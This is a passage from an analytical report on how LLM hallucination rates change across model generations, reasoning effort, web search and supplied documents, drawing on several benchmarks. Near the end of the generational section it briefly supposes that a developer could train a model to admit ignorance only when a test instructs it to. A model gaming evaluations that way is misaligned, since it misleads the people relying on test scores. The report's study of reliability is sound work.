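| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

(The April system card's figures for o4-mini differ slightly, but not enough to affect the comparison.) The two models knew about the same amount, but the newer one made about a third as many errors. Both reason before they answer, so reasoning does not make guessing inevitable. The comparison is not evidence that reasoning training alone leads to abstention, because OpenAI had also rewarded a GPT-5 model for admitting that it could not complete a task. OpenAI has not isolated how much of the difference came from that training.

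On balance, the reward is the main cause and reasoning amplifies its effect. A model that reasons has more room to invent a missing condition, and training will favor the invention if only a definite answer can earn a point. When abstaining also earns a point, the same reasoning can help the model notice that the condition is missing. This would explain why Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning made some models answer more readily and others less. The main evidence against this view is that most of the harm disappeared when Yin and colleagues removed the reasoning step. None of these experiments varied both the reasoning and the credit for abstaining, so they do not show how large each effect is.

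The controlled training runs in these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, except for one Tülu model with 70 billion. Current frontier models are much larger, and their developers do not necessarily train them on right-or-wrong rewards alone. Ravikumar writes that honesty training has already narrowed the gap in deployed models. The reward works the same way at any model size, so a frontier model should face the same pressure to guess wherever its training scores an abstention as an error. How much it guesses as a result depends on the mix of rewards and questions its developer chose.

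## Have hallucination rates fallen from one model generation to the next?

Between late 2025 and September 2026, hallucination rates fell sharply for OpenAI's and Google's best models and rose for Anthropic's, but all three companies' models gave wrong answers to a smaller share of questions. AA-Omniscience is the clearest record of this because Artificial Analysis applies the same definitions to every developer's models.

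When the test launched in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found only three models that gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, about 5. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were more accurate than most, but their hallucination rates were over three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The launch announcement gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another.

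The table tracks the three companies' leading models on the original version of the test. Artificial Analysis published at least two figures for each model, and the numbers in italics are calculated from those, so they may be off by a point or two.

| Developer | Model | Results from | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | *86%* | *37%* | 20 |
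| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sep 2026 | *59%* | 92% | *38%* | *21* |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 63% | 51% | *19%* | 43 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Mar 2026 | 56% | *91%* | *40%* | 16 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mar 2026 | 55% | *49%* | *22%* | 33 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Sep 2026 | 50% | 15% | *8%* | 42 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | *36%* | 48% | *31%* | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Aug 2026 | 61% | *62%* | *24%* | 37 |
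| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Sep 2026 | 65% | 64% | *22%* | 43 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 67% | 73% | *24%* | 43 |

Until GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's models guessed at nearly every question they could not answer. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the April leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, but its net score of 20 means it got about 37% of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol guessed at 92% of the questions it could not answer, while Astra guessed at 51% and was four points more accurate overall.

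The hallucination rate of Google's Gemini models fell in two steps. In March, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro with almost the same accuracy but net scores of 16 and 33, so the newer model must have given far fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the rate then fell to 15% with Gemini 4 Argon.

Anthropic's models started out much more cautious and moved the other way. Of the questions Claude 4.1 Opus did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to about half. Its successors answered many more questions correctly but also guessed more readily. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* says Opus 5's hallucination rate rose because the model answered more often when unsure. Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same pattern in Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy it had measured.

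### Knowing more or guessing less

The formula for the wrong-answer share separates gains in knowledge from changes in guessing. For GPT-5.5, the share was (1 − 0.57) × 0.86, or 37%. If GPT-5.5 had matched Astra's accuracy but kept its own hallucination rate, its share would have been (1 − 0.63) × 0.86, or 32%. Astra also had a lower hallucination rate, so its share was (1 − 0.63) × 0.51, or 19%.

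By this calculation, about 5 points of the improvement came from accuracy and 13 from abstention. Changing the hallucination rate first gives 3 and 15, because an extra right answer prevents fewer errors in a model that seldom guesses. There is no correct order, so the next table gives both results as a range. A minus sign means fewer wrong answers.

| Change of model | Wrong-answer share | Points due to accuracy | Points due to abstention |
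|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | 37% → 19% | −3 to −5 | −13 to −15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 38% → 19% | −2 to −4 | −15 to −17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% → 22% | +1 | −19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon | 22% → 8% | +1 to +2 | −15 to −17 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5 | 31% → 22% | −14 to −19 | +5 to +10 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 | 22% → 24% | −1 | +3 |

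More frequent abstention accounts for at least 70% of OpenAI's improvement and all of Google's, since Google's accuracy fell at both steps. By contrast, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus only because it got so many more questions right. It was also more likely to guess, which cancelled part of that gain.

Anthropic's case gives the by-product view limited support. A developer can reduce false answers by making a model more accurate, even if the model also becomes less cautious. But its models' wrong answers fell by only 9 per 100 questions while accuracy rose by about 30 points. Google cut wrong answers by 18 per 100 between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro with no gain in accuracy.

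Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones than Fable 5, so its additional answers were right about half the time. These gains and losses cancel out in the net score, but a user who cannot check the answers might not consider the two models equally good.

If Fable 5.1 kept its accuracy but guessed as rarely as Argon, it would answer about 5% of the questions wrong instead of 24%, and its net score would be 62. The actual gain would be smaller, because a model that abstains more also withholds some right answers. No model in the table comes close to combining Fable 5.1's accuracy with Argon's low rate of guessing.

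The split into accuracy and abstention is only approximate. Argon's lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean it had stored fewer facts than Gemini 3.1 Pro, since it may have declined questions it would have got right. Answers that the grader marks as partially correct also affect the hallucination rate, although there seem to be few. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, and its right and wrong answers add up to 91%, which leaves about 2% partially correct.

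### Gemini 4 Argon

Artificial Analysis reports that Argon's hallucination rate of 15% is the lowest of any model that scores at least 45 on its Intelligence Index, an average of tests in areas such as coding, science and professional work. Per 100 questions, Argon gave about 5 fewer right answers and 14 or 15 fewer wrong ones than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the only difference was that Argon withheld some answers the older model would have given, roughly three quarters of those answers would have been wrong.

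Argon and Astra have similar net scores, 42 and 43, but Astra gave 13 more right answers and 11 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Among answers that were clearly right or wrong, 87% of Argon's were right, compared with 77% of Astra's.

Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Argon scores higher than Astra once the penalty *p* for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.1, just above the penalty of 1 used in the net score. When *p* is 3, Argon scores about 28 and Astra about 6. When *p* is 9 (the 90% threshold), Argon scores about −18 and Astra about −107. Argon is careful by current standards, but under that rule it would do worse than a model that never answered, which would score zero.

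Artificial Analysis gives Argon a hallucination rate of 4%, not 15%, on the leaderboard for version 1.1 of the test. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists further changes in that version: the company dropped the 600 questions it had published, added new ones, and revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. The methodology does not explain Argon's result.

Repairing faulty questions could be part of the reason, since faulty questions account for a larger share of a model's errors when it makes few. A different grader is not the reason, because Artificial Analysis switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for grading in August, before it tested Argon, and still uses it.

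Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 on both versions, which gives a rough idea of how much the new questions matter. Fable 5.1's wrong-answer share was about 24% on the first version and 22% on the second. The same two-point drop would have taken Argon's share from about 8% to 6%, but it fell to about 2%. Argon may abstain unusually readily on the new questions, or Google may have changed the model, which only selected users could try in September. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and the drop from 15% to 4% should not be counted as progress.

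Google's later Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new leaderboard with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Argon's accuracy on the same questions is at most about 48%, since its net score is not among the top three. Carbon therefore guesses somewhat more than Argon and gets many more questions right.

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 68%, but its net score is 46, below Carbon's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, between the two. These results predate figures for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, so they do not show which company's newest model hallucinates least.

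### Are more capable models less likely to guess?

In September 2026, models with similar scores on the Intelligence Index did not have similar hallucination rates, which suggests that caution does not come with general ability.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 54% |
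| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 49% |

Three models tied at 53 on the Index had hallucination rates of 15%, 51% and 73%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by far the weakest of the six, guessed about as often as Astra. The Index is even slightly biased towards showing a relationship between score and hallucination rate, because hallucination rate makes up 5% of the score. That gives Argon an advantage of less than two points over Astra.

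Accuracy, by contrast, does rise with a model's ability and size. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience at its launch but 15th for avoiding hallucination. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* attributes the model's lead in net score mainly to accuracy.

Among models of known size, the smallest often have the lowest hallucination rates. On the September leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had a rate of 1%. A model this small can reach 1% by declining to answer almost every question, so the low rate is not a sign of great reliability.

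A more informative pair on the same leaderboard is G9v3-3B and G9v3-39A5B, which appear from their names to be versions of one model with 3 billion and 39 billion parameters. Their rates were 12% and 13%, so a thirteenfold difference in size made almost no difference to how often they guessed.

The launch results from November 2025 fit this pattern. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than Anthropic's larger Sonnet and Opus models, which both had rates of 48%. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a higher net score than versions of Kimi K2, which have about a trillion, because Llama's hallucination rate was only 51%. Grok 4, which has 3 trillion parameters according to Elon Musk, had the highest accuracy of any model but not the highest net score.

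xAI, the developer of Grok, later produced a model with a very low rate. Grok 4.20 led the April leaderboard at 17%. However, its net score was no higher than GPT-5.5's, which was third at 20, so its accuracy cannot have been above about 32%. GPT-5.5 had 57%. A ranking by hallucination rate alone would put Grok first without revealing that it answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly.

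More reasoning before answering also changes little. GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at the next setting up. On Artificial Analysis's August leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 gained one point of accuracy and two points of net score between its two highest settings. These differences are much smaller than those between developers.

These results agree with Li's finding, on a different set of questions, that hallucination rates vary with the developer and the generation of training rather than with parameter count. The leading models also differ in their hallucination rates, which rules out a simple form of the by-product view, in which any sufficiently capable model learns to stop guessing.

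### Graders, refusals and substitute models

Some apparent changes between generations come from changes in how Artificial Analysis grades the test. It first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, then switched to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to GPT-5.6 Luna in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) said its August update raised scores slightly and left rankings largely unchanged.

The effect on hallucination rates may have been larger. At launch in June, Claude Fable 5 had a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 55%, which imply an accuracy of about 61% and a wrong-answer share of about 21%. By September, Artificial Analysis was reporting an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which imply a wrong-answer share of 22%. The wrong-answer share had barely increased, but the hallucination rate was about nine points higher.

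The rate can rise this way because its denominator shrinks. Suppose a model answers 61 questions correctly, answers 21 wrongly, and gives partial answers or abstains on the other 18. Its rate is 21/39, or 54%. If a new grader accepts four of the 18 as correct, the rate becomes 21/35, or 60%, with no additional errors. This probably explains most of Fable 5's rise. Opus 5's rate shifted similarly, from a reported 50% at launch to an implied 62% in August.

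Part of the rise in Anthropic's hallucination rates since November 2025 therefore comes from the grader. The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 does not, because Artificial Analysis reported both figures together in September. Chance is also unlikely to explain that nine-point gap, since each rate is based on about 2,000 questions that the model did not answer correctly and would typically vary by only about a point.

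The change of grader probably didn't create OpenAI's improvement either. GPT-5.5 was graded before the change and Astra after it, but the new grader seems to have raised hallucination rates. It may also have contributed to Astra's higher accuracy. Artificial Analysis's September comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, and abstention plays an even larger role in the improvement there.

A few published figures look like plain mistakes. The March leaderboard listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%, down from 48% at launch. A rate of zero would mean the model gave no wrong answers to 6,000 difficult questions, so the launch figure is far more plausible.

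When Anthropic's safety systems flag a request as potentially harmful, Fable 5 can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions from tests that include AA-Omniscience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers, so the published results combine two models' answers.

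The blending probably has a modest effect on accuracy. If 8% of the questions went to a model that was 15 points less accurate, the combined accuracy would be about one point lower than Fable 5's own. The effect on the hallucination rate could be somewhat larger, because the substitute would account for more than 8% of the missed questions.

For Fable 5.1, the substitute could be Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and it produced about 4% of the system's text across the Index. This is a share of text, while the earlier 8% is a share of tasks, so the two figures do not show that substitution became less common.

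Without a substitute, safety refusals would probably also distort the results by lowering a model's hallucination rate without making it any better at recognizing its limits. AA-Omniscience has a single grade for questions that a model does not attempt, so a model that refused a biology question as dangerous would presumably get the same grade as one that admitted not knowing the answer.

Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. The company published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Neither set shows how Fable 5 would have answered the questions it refused.

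### What OpenAI reports about ordinary use

The questions in AA-Omniscience are difficult, so a model that gets a fifth of them wrong does not have the same error rate on everyday requests. The evaluations in OpenAI's system cards are closer to ordinary use, but they do not form a continuous series across model generations.

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI tested models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing available, and had another model check the replies for factual errors. The share of claims with an error was 65% lower for GPT-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of replies with at least one major error was 78% lower. For GPT-5-main, which answers without extended reasoning, these shares were 26% and 44% lower than for GPT-4o.

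These improvements are large, and they concern questions that people actually ask. However, a model can avoid an error in a long reply by knowing the fact, finding it online, or leaving the claim out, and OpenAI's figures do not separate these causes. The short questions in AA-Omniscience at least separate right answers from abstentions.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged earlier models' mistakes. This may favor Astra, which can do better partly by making different mistakes. The Astra results therefore cannot extend the GPT-5 comparison, and neither evaluation measures the error rate a typical user would see in 2026.

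### Why the causes are hard to separate

Developers change several things at once between model generations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol, more capable on most other tests, and much less likely to guess. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Any of these three kinds of work could have contributed to the drop in guessing.

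Argon's results are no easier to interpret. It scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, so Google had changed far more than the model's willingness to abstain. Argon also wrote more than twice as much text per task on the Index as Astra did, and longer reasoning makes some models more cautious.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same accuracy, but the hallucination rate fell from about 91% to 49%. A much larger model, or one trained on much more data, should recall more obscure facts and so score higher on accuracy. The drop therefore suggests a change in how the model learned to respond when it lacked an answer, which usually happens in post-training. It is also possible that Gemini 3.1 Pro knew more but abstained on more questions it could have answered, and the two effects on accuracy happened to cancel out.

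Rates did not fall with every new model. GPT-5.6 Sol was no more cautious than GPT-5.5. Fable 5.1 scored four points higher than Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index but guessed more. If gains in general ability reliably reduced guessing, both newer models should have guessed less than their predecessors.

Developers may also have begun to train with tests like this one in mind. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index in January 2026, so a lower hallucination rate now raises a model's headline score. A developer could train a model to admit ignorance when the test instructs it to, without making it equally cautious in ordinary conversation. The close match between scores on published and private questions does not rule this out.

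The drops in hallucination rates at OpenAI and Google neither contradict nor confirm Kalai and colleagues' prediction about models trained only for accuracy, because neither company claims to train that way and outsiders cannot see the rewards used in training. The record does show that hallucination rates can fall by half or more in a single generation, and can rise in a model that is better at almost everything else.

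## Do the gains hold in long answers, with documents and with web search?

The gains partly hold. Larger and newer models make fewer unsupported claims in long answers, and web search removes many of the errors they would make from memory. But even the best systems get many details wrong on hard questions, and faithfulness to supplied documents has not improved steadily from one model to the next.

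Short quizzes such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience can be misleading because each question tests a single fact, and the model either answers or declines. In a long answer, a model can get most of its claims right and still invent a date or a citation. It can also avoid errors by saying less. Because a model predicts each word from the text so far, an early mistake can lead to later ones.

According to a chart from OpenAI, GPT-5-thinking made far fewer wrong claims than o3 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations with browsing available, and only slightly fewer correct ones. The share of claims that were wrong was 12.7% for o3 and 4.5% for GPT-5-thinking. The average response contained 7.7 correct claims for o3 and 7.2 for GPT-5-thinking. These figures imply about 1.1 wrong claims per response for o3 and 0.3 for GPT-5-thinking, a drop of more than two thirds.

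OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking with browsing got only about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact and FActScore, two tests of long answers. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) argues that such tests have become too easy because they ask about well-documented subjects. SimpleQA also becomes too easy once a model can search. GPT-5-thinking then answers 95.1% of the questions correctly, close to the limit for a test in which about 3% of the questions are faulty.

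### A harder test of long answers

Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim, except in the coding conversations. Half of the questions about research papers come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000.

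An automated judge extracts individual claims, searches the web and reads the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs. A claim passes only if its source exists as described and supports it. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but described its questions as time-sensitive, when the paper requires answers that do not change. For coding, the judge fails a whole response if its code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

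The judge agreed with two human annotators on 97% of references but only 88% of content. That check covered ten responses, all to research questions, so small differences between models mean little. A true claim also fails the test if the cited source does not support it, so a failure rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the claims are false.

The table shows how often models of different sizes failed without web search. The first three columns show shares of claims, and the coding column shows the share of responses.

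| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64% | 93% | 93% | 55% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 93% | 96% | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 87% | 86% | 37% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |

The average falls at each step up in both families, but most of the improvement is in law and coding. Between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5, failures fell by more than 20 points in each, but by only 6 points on research papers and 3 on medical guidelines. Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles and function names recur all over the web, while the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text. If so, these results fit the earlier evidence that learning rare facts takes a very large increase in model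 size.

Newer models also did better. GPT-5.2 averaged 59% without reasoning, compared with 72% for GPT-5.

### Reasoning helps, but more of it may not

Switching on reasoning reduced GPT-5's average from 72% to 65% and GPT-5.2's from 59% to 54%. It made no meaningful difference to DeepSeek-V3.2, which averaged 76% without reasoning and 77% with it. Fan and colleagues varied the effort setting on the legal questions to test whether more reasoning would help.

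| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | – |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.2 got most of its improvement from the lowest effort setting. Its hallucination rate then rose at medium effort and fell again at high effort. Some of this variation may be chance, since the claims at each setting came from only 100 conversations and one mistaken citation can recur within a conversation. Claude's rate hardly changed.

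Fan and colleagues point out that models write longer and more detailed answers when they reason more, which creates more opportunities for error. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources without reasoning and 920 at high effort. The additional claims would raise the percentage that fail only if they were harder to get right than the others. But even if the percentage stays the same, a longer answer contains more errors. The published percentages don't capture this increase, because the judge checked at most five claims per response.

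On a separate set of 350 short questions, reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more often and DeepSeek less often. The models abstained more readily on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because a model has seen enough about an obscure paper to encourage a guess, but too little to get it right.

### How one error leads to another

On the three subjects that require citations, models failed more often in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first response reappeared later in the conversation. In coding, models failed less often as the conversation went on, apparently because the questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

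Errors can also build up within a single response. *Reliability Scales Inversely*, from July 2026, estimates how the share of unsupported claims changes between the start and end of a long answer. The table shows its results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the LongFact++ test. The last two columns are calculated by multiplying the starting share by one plus the relative rise.

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points |
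|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

On this test, the largest model is more accurate throughout the response, and even its final claims are much more accurate than the smallest model's first ones. Averaged over the whole response, 75% of the largest model's claims had support, compared with 37% of the smallest model's. The paper's opening sentence, "Bigger language models are less reliable," is therefore wrong on this test in the ordinary sense of "reliable".

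The relative rise also exaggerates the contrast. An error rate that starts at 63% can rise by at most 59% before reaching 100%, while one that starts at 11% can rise far more. Measured in percentage points, the decline is greatest at 4 billion parameters and smaller in the three larger models.

Part of the finding holds despite this objection, because it also appears in odds, which have no upper limit. Over the course of a response, the odds that a claim is unsupported rise about 1.5-fold for the smallest model and 3.1-fold for the largest, so the largest model loses some of its initial advantage. A short quiz resembles the start of a response, where that advantage is greatest, so quiz scores probably overstate how much scale improves long answers.

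The larger model's advantage may disappear in some settings. On subjects taken from real chatbot conversations, the 32-billion-parameter model starts at 45% unsupported, compared with 59% for the 4-billion-parameter model. By the end, their rates are about 85% and 82%, too close to separate given the uncertainty in the estimates. This result supports the paper's title better than the LongFact++ results do. On biographies, however, the relative rise for the open OLMo 3 models was smaller at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion, although the estimate for the larger model is very uncertain.

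The paper also measures how often one unsupported claim follows another. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim is 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it is 1.71 times as likely. But after a supported claim, the next claim is unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and only 29% of the time in the larger one. Multiplying these rates by the ratios above gives rates of about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model is therefore less likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim than the smallest model is after a supported one.

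Errors could cluster just because some subjects are harder than others. To test for a causal effect, the researcher used a stronger model to adjust the word choices of six smaller ones. The adjustment steered each model away from words on which its disagreement with the stronger model was unusual, while keeping their average disagreement the same. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35–74%, so the subject alone does not determine later errors. Some of the improvement may still come from the stronger model's knowledge, which an ordinary chatbot would not have.

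A model's uncertainty is also a poor warning once a run of errors has begun. Semantic entropy, a common way to detect errors, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. It was 28–34% lower for errors that immediately followed another error than for the first error in a run. A system that abstains when semantic entropy is high would therefore be more likely to catch the first error than later ones.

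### When the context is false

*PHRBENCH* (2026) tests how models handle a false statement in the text they are given. Its 460 questions cover chemistry, biomedicine, physics and coding. The researchers paired each question with one true passage and several false ones, 3,900 in total. Some false passages misreport a condition of the problem, and others contradict a scientific rule or rely on outdated theories.

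False passages reduced accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 18 models. The table gives results for six of them. The last column shows how often a model explicitly corrected the false statement, whether or not its final answer was right.

| Model | Accuracy with true passage | Accuracy with false passage | Corrected the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 8% |
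| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.5% | 48.3% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 4% |

Larger models in the same family lost more points but also corrected the false statement more often, which the researchers describe as a tension between vulnerability and error correction. Larger models lose more partly because they have more accuracy to lose. Both Qwen2.5 models lost about 15% of their original accuracy, despite the difference in size. In the Qwen3 family, however, the loss grew from 5% to 19%, so higher starting accuracy doesn't explain every case.

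The larger Qwen models in the table still gave more right answers than the smaller ones when the passage was false. But GPT-5.2, the most accurate of the 18 models with true passages, was less accurate than the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini with false ones. Its responses averaged only about 45 tokens, so it may have rejected some false statements without writing a correction, but that would not explain its 17-point loss of accuracy.

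Models also sometimes corrected a false statement without reaching the right answer. The most successful model, Qwen3-235B, corrected the statement and answered correctly in only 25% of its responses. The researchers supplied the false statements, so these results may not fully apply to a model's own mistakes. The true passages may also have helped the models, in which case part of the drop in accuracy comes from losing that help.

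### How much web search helps

Search should help keep one error from leading to the next by giving a model something to check its claims against. In HalluHard, search improved results substantially on average, with two exceptions.

| | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 34% → 36% | 45% → 33% |
| Research papers | 75% → 53% | 84% → 30% |
| Medical guidelines | 74% → 49% | 86% → 29% |
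| Coding | 32% → 16% | 26% → 29% |
| Average | 54% → 38% | 60% → 30% |

Search halved Claude's average failure rate, but Claude's coding failures and GPT-5.2's legal failures rose slightly. Both increases are small enough that they may be noise, so they are better evidence that search didn't help in those areas than that it did harm.

On research papers, web search removed a larger share of the bad references than of the unsupported content. The share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28% to 6%, and the share with content that the cited source did not support fell from 74% to 52%. For Claude, these shares fell from 39% to 7% and from 84% to 30%.

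Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, so a model could find the right paper and still have to guess at the details. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Claude's lower failure rate may therefore be partly due to easier sources.

People disagree about whether search solves hallucination largely because they disagree about which questions to test. A model usually needs only one page that states the answer to a SimpleQA question, but in HalluHard it has to find a suitable source for each claim, read it and describe it accurately.

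*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of intermediate difficulty, a set of four Google benchmarks covering facts from memory, web search, supplied documents and images. Many of the search questions require several facts. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers, whom the model must first identify from their Olympic records. Every model uses the same search tool, so differences in results come from the models (Google DeepMind, *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, 2025).

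Across 15 models, accuracy ranged from 16% to 76% on the memory questions but only from 60% to 84% on the search questions. GPT-5 mini scored 16% from memory and 68% with search, and the remaining 32% of its search results includes abstentions as well as wrong answers. The scores suggest that a model with poor recall can do fairly well when it can look things up, but they do not measure how much search adds, because the two sets contain different questions.

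### Staying within supplied documents

In the FACTS grounding test, a model has to write a long response that the supplied document supports. It doesn't need to recall facts or search for them, but newer models have not consistently done better than older ones.

| Model | Memory | Search | Supplied documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
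| GPT-4.1 | 51.5% | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.5% | 66.2% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 62.4% | 50.0% |

Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 35% on memory questions and 55% on search questions. Google DeepMind highlighted both improvements when it announced the benchmark. But on supplied documents, the share of unsuccessful responses rose from 26% to 31%, an increase of about a fifth. The two models' confidence intervals do not overlap, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

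OpenAI's scores are even less regular. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did worse with documents than GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, although both beat it at search. GPT-5 did much better than all three, but GPT-5.1 scored 20 points lower than GPT-5. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). This was only two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from the previous December. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led on search with 85.6% and on memory with 78.9%.

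The FACTS image test shows that one model can give more complete answers than another and still make more errors. To pass, a response must include the essential facts and contradict nothing that the graders know to be true. Gemini 3 Pro included the essential facts in 68% of its responses, compared with 60% for GPT-5. But only 57% of Gemini's responses were free of contradictions, compared with 65% of GPT-5's. Their overall scores, 46% and 44%, are too close to show which model is better.

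Vectara, a company that builds systems for answering questions from documents, has tracked hallucination in a simpler task, summarization, since 2023. Each model on its leaderboard summarizes a set of articles that the company keeps private. A detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models still frequently contradict the text they are given or add unsupported information.

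Reasoning models have often done worse on this task than models that answer directly. For example, Vectara found that DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. This agrees with the FACTS results for o3 and o4-mini, but not with those for GPT-5, which also reasons. The cause is therefore more likely to be something in how developers trained the earlier reasoning models than reasoning itself.

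Fan and colleagues object that tests of this kind partly measure whether a model obeys the instruction to use only the document. A reasoning model may be especially prone to adding true facts from memory, since it recalls things partly by writing out related facts. Such an addition is weak evidence of whether the model would guess when it lacks an answer. But someone who asks for a summary of a contract needs to know what the contract says, and can't tell from the summary which statements came from elsewhere.

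## What does training aimed at honesty add, and what does it cost?

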